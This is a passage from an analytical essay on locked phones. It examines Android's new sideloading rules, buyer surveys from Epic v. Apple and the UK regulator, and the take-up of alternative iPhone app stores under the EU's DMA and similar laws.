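Owners who can't wait a day can use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a program that lets a computer send commands to a phone. The owner turns on debugging in Developer Options, connects the phone to the computer with a cable, approves the computer on the phone's screen and types a command to install the app. Google exempts these installs from verification because developers need to test unfinished apps. It has no command to skip the 24-hour wait, but says it will consider one.

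ADB is quick for people who know it, and a scammer would struggle to talk a frightened person through setting up developer tools. ADB is much less useful to someone whose only computer is a phone.

Google also created limited distribution accounts, which require neither a fee nor a government ID. Account holders have to authorize each device they share apps with. The limit was 20 devices at first, and Google raised it to 50 in November, according to Pogorelec. That is enough for a family or a school class. A community group with 200 members, or an anonymous developer whose privacy app has thousands of users, would need to register fully or ask users to go through the flow.

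Some developers can't register, even if their apps are harmless, because US law bars Google from dealing with people in certain sanctioned countries. Google won't run the checks on phones in countries under comprehensive sanctions, but these developers' users elsewhere will need ADB or the flow to install their apps. According to Biometric Update's *Fight over developer ID verification reshapes Android debate*, the coalition's letter in February had raised a broader fear that registration would let Google disable any app, for any reason, on all certified devices.

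### How Android users received the flow

Shortly after Google published the steps, the news site Android Authority asked its readers about them and received over 7,300 votes. Android Authority's *Survey shows something bigger than sideloading is bothering Android users* gives the results:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| The changes make Android less open and hurt power users | 48% |
| Google's reasoning is understandable, but the approach is overkill | 31% |
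| The change is a worthwhile trade for better security | 18% |
| It doesn't affect me, because I don't usually sideload | 3% |

The first two answers add up to 79%, the figure Android Authority repeated in August. In October, Keverenge put the total at 82%. That is the share of respondents who did not choose the third answer, so it may mistakenly include the 3% who said the change didn't affect them.

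Even the correct figure doesn't represent Android users in general. People who read a website about Android care more about their phones than most owners do, and readers who were annoyed had more reason to vote. If only 2% of owners strongly objected to the flow, but they were 40 times as likely as other owners to visit the site and answer the poll, they would cast about 45% of the votes. With 7,300 votes, the random error is only about one percentage point, but a larger poll of the same readership would have the same bias.

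By Google's own count, however, registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide, so the flow concerns less than 1%. But that figure doesn't measure how many people use unregistered apps. If every owner had 25 apps, and one owner in five had a single unregistered app among them, such apps would account for just 0.8% of installs. Neither the poll nor Google's count therefore shows whether the number of owners who will miss something is small or quite large.

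The poll is more useful as a guide to what enthusiasts dislike. Of the voters, 49% either supported the change or said they understood the reasons for it. Many of the comments were about the wait. One reader, who sometimes needed to install an app for work immediately, threatened to stop buying Android phones. Another thought the process "a really good idea" as long as the permission could last indefinitely. OSnews' *Google to introduce overly onerous hoops to prevent “sideloading”* describes some frightening warnings and perhaps one restart as "kind of okay", but says that developer mode and a day's delay are there to discourage everyone.

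So even some of the plan's harshest critics would accept a locked default if it were easy enough to turn off. The OSnews writer also saw no remaining reason to choose Android over an iPhone. Someone who switched to an iPhone for that reason would be protesting Android's restrictions by buying a more restricted phone, and the sale would look like support for locked-down computing.

### Older ways out on Chromebooks and Macs

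Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, have had a way out, called developer mode, for much longer. To enter it, the owner holds down a combination of keys to reach a recovery screen and then confirms the change. The laptop first erases everything stored on it. After that, it shows a warning at every start that it is no longer checking its operating system, and following the prompt to turn the checks back on erases the laptop again.

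These measures address a different danger than Android's delay does. A thief or snooping colleague who has ten minutes alone with a Chromebook can't use developer mode to read the owner's files, because switching to it deletes them. The recurring warning also alerts the next person who uses the machine that developer mode is on. Most people keep their ChromeOS files in an online account, so an owner who chooses to switch loses little. The owner gains control of the operating system itself, whereas Android's process only lets users install more apps.

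On a Mac, the owner overrides Apple one app at a time. When the Mac blocks an app that Apple hasn't checked, the owner can go to the privacy and security settings, click "Open Anyway" and enter a password. This takes about a minute, so a scammer could talk a victim through it in one phone call. But the Mac will still block the next unchecked app. Android's process is much slower the first time and offers much less protection afterwards. Combining the two, with a day's wait for each new developer, would protect people better from phone scams, though enthusiasts would presumably hate it.

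### Whether Google can narrow the way out later

Opponents of the flow worry most that it may not last. Google delivers it, even to phones running 2016 versions of Android, through Google Play services, which it updates separately from the operating system. F-Droid's developers warn in *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation* that "Google can modify, restrict, or remove it at any time". For example, Google could lengthen the wait or drop the "indefinitely" option.

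The objection is right about Google's power. Google says in *Understanding Android developer verification* that sideloading is "not going anywhere", but this is a statement of intent on a help page that Google can rewrite. The objection is weaker as a forecast. Keep Android Open warned that the flow existed only as a blog post and some mockups, but Google has since released it. Since August 2025, most changes to the exceptions have favored people who want to leave the locked default: Google added the flow, let owners carry it over to new phones and raised the limit for hobbyists. But it made these changes while people were watching and complaining, and the main restriction has yet to take effect.

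The Mac has a longer record. In 2016, Apple removed the Mac setting that allowed apps from anywhere. In 2024, it removed a shortcut that let people open an unchecked app by Control-clicking it. Both changes made the override slower, but Apple still allowed it. If Google follows the same course, Android owners can expect more steps and a less visible setting rather than a sudden ban. Such small changes may also provoke less protest than Google's 2025 plan did.

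Only an outside authority could require Google to keep the way out. *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle* (Lasota, Palepu and Presutti, 2026) uses the American telephone network as a precedent. The Bell System had argued that other companies' equipment would endanger the network, but in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm it. The article accepts that the security concerns about Android may be real, but denies that they justify central control by Google where less restrictive methods would work. The comparison has limits, because malware can harm the phone's owner as well as other people, and the owner may want protection from it.

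Lucas Lasota also runs the legal program of the Free Software Foundation Europe, which raised the matter with the European Commission in June 2026. According to Clubic's *L’Europe veut forcer Google à permettre la désinstallation de l’IA sur Android*, the group wants developers to have access to Android's interoperability functions without a Google account or contract. The Commission's draft measures would make that access free but would still let Google require an account.

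Even a legal guarantee for the flow might not be enough. Some banks already refuse phones with Developer Options on. If banks also began to refuse phones that allow unverified apps, users would give up much more by using the flow, even if Google didn't change it.

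## Why people buy locked devices

People have been buying locked phones since 2007, and companies, regulators and economists have asked many of them why. If the defenders of locked devices are right, buyers should often mention security, and perhaps the lock itself, whereas the critics would expect them to talk mostly about other things. Google's new Android rules have barely begun, so there isn't yet evidence from them of how many owners resent a lock.

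### The evidence in Epic v. Apple

The most thorough debate over this question took place in a lawsuit. In August 2020, Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, tried to avoid Apple's 30% commission by adding its own payment system to the iPhone version. Apple removed the game from the App Store, and Epic sued, arguing that Apple had a monopoly over the distribution of iPhone apps.

In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit listed the narrow conditions under which American courts treat a single brand as its own market. The law presumes that customers knew what they were agreeing to, so Epic had to prove much of what critics of locked devices believe. Among other things, it had to show that buyers didn't generally know about Apple's restrictions when they chose the phone, and that switching to another phone would cost them a significant amount.

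According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), Apple relied on internal surveys in which 50% to 62% of iPhone users in most countries, and over 70% in India and Brazil, said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy the phone. For the iPad, the range was 76% to 89%. Even Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic, owned an iPhone partly because he thought it was more secure and private than an Android phone.

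Many buyers seem to care about security, but these figures don't measure how much they value the lock itself. Apple's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021) describes the iPad result as concerning the security and privacy of owners' information, which might make people think of encryption or a fingerprint reader. Buyers can also call a feature important when it didn't decide their purchase. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted that Apple's review of apps protects users from fraud, but she also found that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor, so a buyer may value the review but not the lock.

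Epic's experts offered little evidence against this. The economist Susan Athey described the obstacles to moving from an iPhone to Android, but had not measured them or surveyed any users, and the judge gave her testimony little weight. Another expert, Rossi, asked iPhone and iPad owners whether they would have spent differently over the past month if in-app purchases had cost 5% more. Of those who gave a definite answer, 81% said they would have changed nothing, and only 1.3% said they would have moved to another make of phone or tablet. Epic's side concluded that demand hardly responded to price. The judge objected that respondents were not told the increase would be permanent, and that satisfied customers might answer the same way as trapped ones.

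When Apple removed Fortnite from its store, players lost a game they already used. Epic's economist David Evans found that people who had played only on Apple devices moved 16.7% of their playing time elsewhere over the next ten weeks. But most people keep a phone for years, and Google had removed Fortnite from its own store at the same time, so the data can't show how many people would leave the iPhone for Android over a missing app.

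Epic did not survey buyers about whether they knew of the lock. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that there was no evidence they were unaware of it, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her in 2023 without deciding whether switching costs were significant. Epic lost the point because it had the burden of proof. If Apple had been required to prove that buyers knew, the lack of surveys might have counted against Apple.

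The appeal judges also wrote, in a passage quoted by the news site 9to5Mac, that people who value security and privacy can choose a closed platform by buying an iPhone. Dailey and Apple's Neuenschwander had made nearly the same argument. The EFF had objected to similar reasoning in the trial ruling, arguing that customers can know about a restriction when they buy and still be locked in later. For example, someone who accepted Apple's terms in 2015 might own five years' worth of apps by 2020 that won't run on phones other than iPhones.

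### How often buyers mention security

Accent's *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025), which the UK's competition regulator commissioned, asked the question in a more revealing way. Researchers wrote to about 35,000 randomly chosen addresses and got 2,851 usable replies, after excluding 122 people who had no say in the brand of their phone. Respondents saw 19 possible reasons for choosing their phone, in random order. They ticked all the reasons that had mattered most to them, then ranked their top three. The table gives some of the answers from iPhone owners.

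| Reason for choosing this iPhone | Ticked it | Ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | 57% | 24% |
| Camera | 50% | 8% |
| Battery life | 46% | 5% |
| Wanted a newer version of the previous phone | 45% | 19% |
| Works with other devices | 39% | 10% |
| Price | 33% | 10% |
| Security features | 23% | 3% |
| Privacy features | 17% | 1% |
| Range and quality of apps to install | 17% | 1% |

iPhone owners were somewhat more likely than Android owners to tick security (23% against 16%), so it does seem to attract some people to Apple. "Brand" might also have been a way of saying "safe". But when Accent asked the iPhone owners who had ticked brand to explain in their own words what they liked about it, only 6% mentioned security and 2% privacy. Familiarity, ease of use and compatibility with other devices each got between 22% and 24%.

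Other surveys rank security much higher. *Consumers in Focus* (2023), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found it among the top three criteria for people in ten countries, including the UK, who were planning to replace their phones. People planning a purchase may name security because it seems the sensible answer, while those recalling a past purchase remember the camera. If so, the British figures are the better guide to actual purchases, although only 7.6% of the letters produced a completed questionnaire.

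Buyers may care about security despite its low ranking. Few people would say they chose a car for its brakes, because they expect every car to have good ones. Similarly, someone who assumes that any well-known phone is safe has no reason to tick security, but might still be upset to lose it. None of the 19 reasons mentioned the lock, so a buyer who wanted it could at best have ticked security features.

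### The cost of leaving

Epic Games' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021) lists the obstacles to moving from an iPhone to Android. The owner has to transfer photographs and contacts, find replacements for apps (the average user had over 100), buy some of them again, learn a new system and perhaps replace chargers and docks. Family members can lose shared features such as parental controls. Apple's executives knew about these obstacles. In 2013, Phil Schiller, then head of marketing, sent colleagues a Goldman Sachs report that referred to the "pain in the neck" factor of switching. Schiller later wrote that offering iMessage, Apple's messaging service, on Android "will hurt us more than help us".

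The judge read such emails as evidence of ordinary competition, since the features that hold customers also make the product more attractive. She found a Google survey more persuasive. In it, 64% of iPhone users said they wouldn't switch because they preferred Apple's system, a result Google presumably didn't want. About 7% of iPhone users switched when they replaced their phones. She also noted that switching had become easier since the early 2010s.

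Accent's findings give some support to both sides. Among iPhone owners who had stayed with Apple, the most common reason was being happy with the brand, which half of them ticked. But 71% ticked at least one barrier, such as losing data or having to learn a new system, and 37% named a barrier as their main reason for staying. That share rose to half among the one in nine who had considered an Android phone and rejected it. People who had switched between the two systems mostly found it easy, although 35% had trouble with at least one step. Those who switched may have been the people who expected the least trouble.

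Some of these barriers would exist whatever Apple did, but others depend partly on its choices. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, suggested that Apple may have more reason than Google to make leaving difficult because it wants to sell devices.

### Green bubbles and matching laptops

Two sets of experiments estimate the monetary value of motives for buying locked devices that are unrelated to the lock. One concerns the color of text messages on iPhones, which show messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green. *Non-User Utility and Market Power* (Bursztyn, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American college students in which about 90% believed that green bubbles stigmatized Android users, often as poorer or less attractive. Even among iPhone owners, 67% would have liked all the bubbles to be blue.

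The researchers then asked iPhone owners how much money they would want in return for having their own messages appear green to other iPhone users for four weeks, with no other change to the phone. The average was $49. A control group, who would only have to upload screenshots and receive a weekly text, wanted $17. The difference of $32 is roughly the price of avoiding a color for a month. (The researchers couldn't really change the color by itself, but participants thought it about 50% likely that they would.)

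In a further experiment, students chose between an iPhone and a similar Android phone as a lottery prize, with cash added to the Android option to equalize their market value. Among students told to assume that green message bubbles would remain, 15.8% chose Android. The share was 7.3 percentage points higher among those told to assume that all bubbles would be blue. So a noticeable number of students chose the iPhone because of message color, which has nothing to do with security, though more than three-quarters still chose it when told the colors would be the same. Students probably care more about such things than their parents do.

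Bursztyn and colleagues also show why sales figures can't reveal such a motive. Let *x* be what the iPhone is worth to a buyer after subtracting its price, *y* the same for an Android phone, and *g* the dollar value of the embarrassment of sending green messages. The buyer chooses the iPhone if *x* > *y* − *g*, or equivalently if *x* + *g* > *y*. Apple therefore sells the same number of phones whether it makes Android owners worse off by *g* or makes the iPhone better by *g*, even though the first harms consumers and the second benefits them. The embarrassment can also outweigh a buyer's dislike of the lock, and sales figures don't show that dislike either.

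The other experiment, in Lidany's *Cross-Product Compatibility, Lock-In, and Market Power* (2024), was a lottery for an Apple or a Samsung laptop. Participants stated how much they would pay for each company's $799 phone if they won. A winner received $799 in cash, and a computer then drew a random price for the phone. If the price was no higher than the winner's offer, the winner bought the phone at that price and kept the rest of the cash. Otherwise the winner kept all the cash. The offer determined whether the winner bought the phone but not the price, so participants did best by stating what the phone was worth to them.

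Participants who knew that a phone and laptop of the same brand could share a clipboard, phone calls and an internet connection offered $75 more for the matching phone, about 9% of its price. Those who said they hadn't known about these features offered $7 more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A feature that people don't know about hardly affects what they will pay, even if they would value it once they knew. The same is probably true of a lock that buyers haven't noticed.

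### Surveys about installing apps

The closest survey on this is from October 2023, when Ipsos asked over 800 adults in each of four countries whether they knew of ways to download an app on their phone other than the Apple and Google stores. Ipsos' *What Regulators Need to Know About Third-Party App Installers* reports that three in four people in the United States and Britain said no, and even more did in France and Germany. Meta paid for the research, which used Meta and Amazon as the alternative stores, so the sponsor had an interest in finding that people needed more options.

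The answers are also hard to interpret. For an iPhone owner in 2023, "no" was very nearly the right answer, since Apple offered ordinary users no other source of apps, so people might have said no whether or not they knew about the lock. The result therefore doesn't show how many knew that Apple forbade alternatives. It does show that most people had no alternative in mind, so they probably hadn't weighed one against the App Store when they bought the phone.

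When Ipsos showed participants apps being installed through Amazon and Meta, they largely thought this was as safe as using their usual store. They were warier of small or unknown sources, and most wanted the store's operator to have vetted its apps. An American interviewee was comfortable with large public companies because they had a reputation to lose, unlike "Joe's app store". People like this want somebody to check their apps, as Lee argued, but they don't insist that the manufacturer do it.

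Android owners have had more opportunity to form a view, and 26% of those in Accent's sample said they had sideloaded an app on their current phone, which suggests that sideloading is not just a hobby for enthusiasts. Yet 92% of Android owners used Google's store most often. Many people evidently leave the official store once or twice for a particular app and then go back.

Morgan Stanley ran a better-known survey in May 2025 to learn how much commission Apple might lose after a court made it allow links to outside payment pages. Its research service, AlphaWise, asked American iPhone owners how likely they would be to buy an app directly from a developer's website if it cost the same as in the App Store. According to AppleInsider, 28% answered "extremely likely", up from 18% in 2021, and 19% answered "extremely unlikely", up from 11%. A customer who follows an outside payment link pays someone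 other than Apple, but the app can still come from the App Store and pass Apple's review. So the 28% may want to deal with developers directly without objecting to the lock, and the 19% may just not want to give another company their card number.

The same respondents wanted a discount of about 29% to buy outside the App Store, but 48% were at least somewhat likely to do so at the same price. If 29% is an average and that 48% needed no discount, everyone else would have to want about 56% off on average. It is more likely that many people had no settled opinion and answered each question separately.

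### People who choose a stricter lock

A few settings let owners add restrictions to a phone they already have, so the camera, the price and the message bubbles don't affect the decision. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people such as journalists and activists whom governments might attack with expensive spyware. It blocks most kinds of message attachment, some web features and video calls from strangers. People who turn it on clearly value security above convenience, but they give up features rather than a choice of software, because the iPhone already restricted their apps.

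Google's Advanced Protection is better evidence of whether people want the lock itself. On phones with Android 16, released in 2025, it stops the owner from sideloading and restarts a phone that nobody has unlocked for three days. An owner who never sideloads could get much the same result by leaving the ordinary setting alone. Turning on Advanced Protection therefore suggests that the owner wants to be protected from their own future mistakes or from a persuasive caller. A daughter who buys her father an iPhone would recognize this preference for the lock itself. Companies can satisfy it without taking away other people's choice.

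Even so, counting these users would not measure how many people want a lock. Many owners may never come across the option, and some who turn it on may want only its other protections. iPhone owners who are happy with the standard lock have nothing to turn on.

### Which kind of acceptance the purchases support

If the lock affected many people's choice of phone, whether for or against the iPhone, Android owners should often give it as a reason to avoid the iPhone. Accent asked those who had stayed with Android why they hadn't switched. Half said the iPhone was too expensive, and 36% disliked its operating system, which might include its restrictions. Only 2% said they didn't like to be tied in and needed the flexibility to use other companies' products. That answer was not on the list, so they had to think of it themselves. Listing it would surely have raised the number, but it would have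 to rise a great deal to match the half who cited price.

Purchases therefore suggest that most buyers are indifferent to the lock or unaware of it, rather than enthusiastic or resentful. Other features of the phone seem to matter much more to them. No survey described here separates people who know about the lock and don't mind it from people who have never noticed it. A minority buys partly for security, and some of them would probably pay to keep the lock. Critics are right that many iPhone owners would find it troublesome to leave, but there is little sign that the lock would make them want to.

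## What happened when the iPhone was opened to other app stores

Since 2024, the European Union, Japan and Brazil have each made Apple allow alternative app stores, even on iPhones that people already owned. These changes are a better test than sales figures of whether users accept restrictions on where they get apps, because little else about the phone changed. Few people have used the other stores, but Apple set many of the terms on which those stores could compete. Owners may like the App Store, or Apple may have made switching too much trouble for them and too unprofitable for developers.

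### What Apple opened and what it kept closed

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest online platforms, among other duties, to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. That requirement took effect in March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which reviews the law's first two years. A similar Japanese law took full effect in December 2025. In Brazil, Apple settled with the competition regulator and opened the iPhone in June 2026. The settlement's obligations last three years, according to Truth on the Market's *Apple in Brazil* (2026).

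| | EU | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open since | March 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Alternative app stores | From companies that meet Apple's conditions | If Apple authorizes them | If Apple authorizes them |
| Apps straight from a developer's website | Yes, on similar conditions | No | No |
| Notarization by Apple | Every app | Every app | Every app |
| Apple's main charge on apps outside its store | At first €0.50 per install above a million a year. Since October 2026, 5% of digital sales | 5% of digital sales | 5% of digital sales |

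More countries may follow. In October 2026, an Australian federal judge ordered Apple to allow alternative app stores there too (Mendes, 2026, *Apple must open iPhone to alternative app stores in Australia*).

Apple still controls the operating system in all these places. Its announcement for Japan, Apple (2025), describes notarization as automated checks and human review that look for known malware and confirm that an app works as promised. Apple doesn't apply the App Store's content rules to these apps, so other stores can offer content that the App Store bans, such as pornography. The openings therefore helped owners who disagreed with Apple about what is suitable for a phone, but did very little for anyone who wants to run a program that Apple has never seen.

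Apple's original charge in the EU, the Core Technology Fee, could be expensive for developers of popular free apps. Apple counted each user's first install in a year and charged €0.50 for every one above a million. A developer whose app had ten million EU users would owe €4.5 million a year, even if the app earned much less. Developers who stayed in the App Store on Apple's older terms did not pay the fee, so just trying another store was a risk.

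Apple's first compliance summary, Apple (2024), described the openings as new avenues for malware, fraud and scams, and iPhone owners saw warnings on their phones when they tried to install another store.

### How many people use the other stores

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people use the new app stores. The European Commission asks the stores for their install numbers, but its *DMA Review* describes public data on take-up as "difficult to obtain". It reports that the number of different apps people installed through AltStore, one of the new stores, increased overall. It also reports that the stores keep expanding what they offer, but a store can expand its catalog without attracting many customers.

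Baksheev writes in *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live* that alternative stores account for "well under 1%" of iOS app distribution. Baksheev is the chief executive of Onside, one of those stores, and wrote the article partly to persuade game studios to try them. That leaves little reason to understate the market's size, so the low figure is fairly believable. But Baksheev gives no source and doesn't say whether the figure covers the EU or the whole world, which could make a large difference. A worldwide share of 0.5% would be a 5% share in the EU if all of it came from there and the EU had a tenth of the world's iPhone downloads.

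Skich, a store for games, claims that it has passed 700,000 downloads and draws over 100,000 new users to its website each month, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Are developers actually making money on third-party app stores?*. The download count doesn't show how many people use the store regularly, and both Skich and AltStore declined to give revenue figures. Skich says its users download about five times as many games a month as they would through the App Store or Google Play, but people who bother to install a separate store for games were probably keen players already.

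One store, Setapp Mobile, has closed. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, launched it in September 2024 to offer iPhone apps by subscription and shut it on February 16, 2026. MacRumors' *MacPaw Pulls Plug on Setapp Mobile iOS Store* (2026) quotes MacPaw's explanation that the "still-evolving and complex business terms" didn't suit its business.

According to 9to5Mac's *As Europe looks into Setapp Mobile shutdown, Apple goes on the offensive*, Apple and the Commission disagreed about why Setapp Mobile closed. Apple reportedly said the EU had no demand for alternative stores. The Commission was preparing to respond that Apple had not fixed its complicated terms, and Apple replied that the Commission was holding up its proposed changes. MacPaw kept its subscription store for the Mac open, which suggests that some people will pay for such a service on a computer, where Apple's terms don't hinder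 it. But those customers may not be the same people who would want one on a phone.

### What Epic learned from people who gave up

Epic Games opened its own iPhone app store in the EU in August 2024. Epic's *Apple’s Improved 6-Step Install Flow Proves That Scare Screens and Deceptive Design* reports that around 65% of people who tried to install the store used to give up. In July 2025, after pressure from the European Commission, Apple cut the process from 15 steps to 6 and removed a warning screen and a dead end in the phone's settings. The share who gave up then fell to around 25%.

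A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from having fewer steps. Suppose the same share of people, *r*, continue at every step. If 35% complete 15 steps, then *r*¹⁵ = 0.35, so *r* is about 0.932 and nearly 7% of the people who reach each step drop out there. About 66% (0.932⁶) would then finish six steps, but 75% actually did. On this assumption, the shorter process accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points gained, and the other nine came from something else, perhaps the removal of the warning and the dead end.

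Some steps are surely more discouraging than others. If the six that remain were always as easy as they are now, only 47% of people (0.35 ÷ 0.75) must have got through the nine that Apple removed. About 8% of people would then have dropped out at each removed step, compared with 5% at each remaining step. Epic's figures can't separate the effect of a long process from that of a frightening one, because Apple changed both at once.

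The equal-loss model does fit another of Epic's figures reasonably well. It predicts that 57% of people would fail to complete the 12 steps Epic counts on Android, and Epic says more than half of attempts there fail.

Brazil could provide a further test. IBTimes UK's *Epic Games Accuses Apple of Using 'Scare Screens' and 9-Step Trap* reports that Epic counts nine steps there. If people dropped out at each step at the old European rate, 53% would finish; at the new rate, 65% would. The blog post *Brazil* (2025) quotes a report by Hartley Charlton that Brazil's regulator had said Apple's warnings must be neutral and must not add extra steps. *Epic accuses Apple of sidestepping App Store antitrust deal in Brazil* (Mendes, 2026) reports Epic's complaint that Apple is reading its obligations too narrowly.

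Epic uses its figures to lobby regulators, so it has an interest in making Apple's process look bad. The figures also cover only people who tried to install the store. But they suggest that the installation steps alone explain only part of the alternative stores' low share. If nobody had given up during the old 15-step process, Epic would have had 100 installations for every 35 it got, or just under three times as many. If alternative stores had, say, 0.5% of iPhone downloads at the time, the same increase across all of them would have raised their share to only about 1.4%, assuming new users downloaded as many apps as the old ones. Most of the missing customers never started the installation. Some may have heard that the process was a nuisance, but others probably didn't know that there was another store to install.

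### What happened when phones asked people to choose a browser

The DMA also made Apple and Google show browser choice screens, which list browsers in random order and ask the owner to pick a default. People therefore don't have to know in advance that they have a choice. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the screens affected Mozilla's browser, Firefox.

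Mozilla gave the researchers daily counts of the copies of Firefox in use in 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the EU with the change elsewhere over the same weeks, because comparing only the EU before and after March 2024 could have confused the effect of the screens with a worldwide change in Firefox's popularity. For example, if use had grown by 76% in the EU and 10% elsewhere, EU use would be 1.76 ÷ 1.10 = 1.6 times its expected level, an effect of 60%.

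Their model can be written as

log(daily users) = country effect + week effect + *β* × choice screen + error

The country effect accounts for differences in Firefox's popularity between countries, and the week effect for ups and downs that all countries share. The choice-screen term is 1 in EU countries after the law took effect and 0 otherwise. On iPhones and iPads, *β* was 0.468, and since *e*^0.468 is about 1.60, Firefox had 60% more daily users than expected. From the fifteenth month onward, the increase was 113%. The corresponding increases on Android were 6% and 12%. The estimates assume that Firefox would otherwise have followed the same trend in the EU as elsewhere, which is plausible because the trends were broadly similar before the law.

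Much of the gap between the two systems probably comes from who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing owners when they opened Safari, its own browser, while Google showed it mainly on new phones.

The design may have mattered too. At first, iPhone owners could tap "Not Now" and keep Safari. Apple removed that button in iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, and made people scroll through the whole list before choosing. It also began putting a newly chosen browser in Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the screen. In the study's monthly estimates, the effect grew from about 59% in the tenth month, when this version came out, to 98% in the thirteenth. Akesson and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of individual design features.

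Two of the study's researchers work for Mozilla, although Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* calls the authors "independent researchers". The study covers only Firefox, so it can't show how much Safari lost. Firefox also started from a small base, so it could double its users without making much difference to Apple. It averaged about 870,000 daily users on the EU's iPhones and iPads over the four years, so the screens probably added fewer than a million, in a union of about 450 million people. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people misinterpreted an earlier study of Android choice screens as evidence that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's market share.

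Still, iPhone owners could already change their default browser before the DMA, and many of those who picked Firefox did so only when the phone prompted them to choose, so their earlier use of Safari was weak evidence that they preferred it. The Commission saw something similar when the DMA made companies ask permission to combine people's data across services. At some companies, more than 45% of users refused, and in some cases as many as 90% did.

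Apple has not had to show iPhone owners a comparable screen for app stores. Such a screen might well increase the use of alternative stores, but the Firefox result doesn't show by how much. Browsers are free and familiar, and people who choose Firefox still install it from the App Store after Apple has reviewed it, so they continue to rely on Apple's judgment about which apps are safe.

### Why so few people left

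Most people would stay with the App Store because they are satisfied with it and used to it, even if Apple did nothing to discourage them from leaving. Most of the British Android owners in Accent's survey relied mainly on Google's store, though they were free to use others. About a quarter had sideloaded an app. If iPhone owners in the EU behaved the same way, a count of people who regularly got apps from other sources would miss many who did so occasionally.

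But people also need a reason to install another store, and so far most stores have offered few apps that the App Store lacks. Developers have put far fewer games in Epic's iPhone store than in its Android one, which Epic blames on Apple's fees and notarization. To attract developers, Epic has paid the Apple fees that EU developers owe on games in its store, but Epic's Tim Sweeney called this "not financially viable" in the long term.

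No outside developer had joined Epic's store in Japan when it opened, according to Kundu's *Epic Games Store launches on iPhone in Japan*. Publishers reportedly feared retaliation from Apple. Epic also charges developers 12%, and Sweeney complained that Apple's 5% brings the total to 17%. In Brazil, Epic offers only its own games and blames the same 5% charge.

Lower fees might not attract customers even if they attract developers. *App Store Competition* (Llanes and Madio, 2025) shows why with an economic model in which developers earn money from advertising or data as well as from sales, and a store takes a percentage of the sale price but none of the advertising revenue. A high commission then encourages developers to lower their prices, because each extra customer also brings in advertising revenue that isn't subject to the commission.

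Suppose that the most people would pay for an app is spread evenly between $0 and $10, and that each customer brings the developer $2 from advertising. If a store takes a share *c* of the price *p*, the developer earns

(1 − *p*/10) × [(1 − *c*)*p* + 2]

per potential customer. The first factor is the share of people who buy, and the second is what each of them is worth. The developer does best with a price of 5 − 1/(1 − *c*) dollars. That is $3.57 with a 30% commission and $3.86 with a 12% commission, so the developer would like to charge more in the store with the lower fee. But customers who have both stores would then buy from the other one. The developer therefore sets the same price in both, and nobody has a reason to install a second store.

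The model depends on advertising revenue being large relative to the cost of serving each customer, so it may not fit apps that run expensive AI models. A store that also makes the apps can behave differently too. In Brazil, Epic gives players 20% back in store credit when they buy Fortnite items through its own store. Llanes and Madio find that a rival store can compete if it has something exclusive, such as a very popular app.

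A study commissioned by Apple found that lower fees in the EU had not led to lower prices in the App Store (MacRumors, 2025). This seems to support the idea that lower fees don't reach customers, but the study didn't look at prices in other stores or on the web, where customers would have had to go to leave Apple's system.

Fortnite was the kind of exclusive app the model requires. From August 2024, French iPhone owners could install it from Epic's store or AltStore PAL, the EU version of AltStore, as Tweakers' *Epic Games brengt Store-app uit voor Android en iOS* reported. British iPhone owners had no alternative store, and the game did not return to the App Store in either country until May 19, 2026. If most French players who wanted it on their iPhones had already installed it by then, the App Store should have recorded far fewer downloads in France than in Britain, which has about the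 same population.

In the first week of Fortnite's global iOS comeback, people downloaded the game about 366,000 times in France and 307,000 times in Britain, according to estimates in PocketGamer.biz's *Fortnite’s global iOS comeback drives downloads to eight-year high* (2026). The French figure for that week was more than half of all the downloads that Skich has claimed. Some French players may have moved over from Epic's version, and Fortnite may be more popular in France. But many people in France who wanted the game seem to have gone without it on their iPhones for 21 months when they could have got it from another store.

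Those people weren't entirely content with the App Store, because it lacked a game that they downloaded as soon as it arrived there. But they didn't dislike the lock enough to find a way around it. Most had probably never heard of the other stores, or thought that a game they could play on a console wasn't worth the trouble. Apple's claim that there is no demand is therefore too strong, but so is the claim that large numbers of people were waiting for an alternative.

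### What the October 2026 terms may reveal

New terms that Apple (2026) announced in August took effect in the EU on October 1, 2026. Apple now takes 5% of digital sales in apps from outside the App Store instead of charging per install. Developers no longer owe anything for free apps that sell nothing, however many people install them. The terms also let more companies run a store or distribute apps from a website. The Commission's spokesperson welcomed the terms, according to ABC Color's *La CE da la bienvenida a las nuevas condiciones de Apple* (2026).

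The new terms make leaving the App Store moderately more attractive for large developers. Apple takes 26% of their sales there when they use its payment system. At Onside, they would pay 12% to the store and 5% to Apple. On a €10 sale, they would keep €8.30 instead of €7.40, so they could cut the price to about €8.92, an 11% discount, and earn as much as before. In Morgan Stanley's survey, iPhone owners said they wanted a discount of about 29%.

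Most small developers have no such incentive, because they pay Apple 15% in the App Store, less than the 17% they would pay in total at Onside. Apple's lower rates for apps that stay in its store may keep other stores short of apps even though the old fee has gone. If so, low use in 2027 still wouldn't show that owners are happy with the lock.

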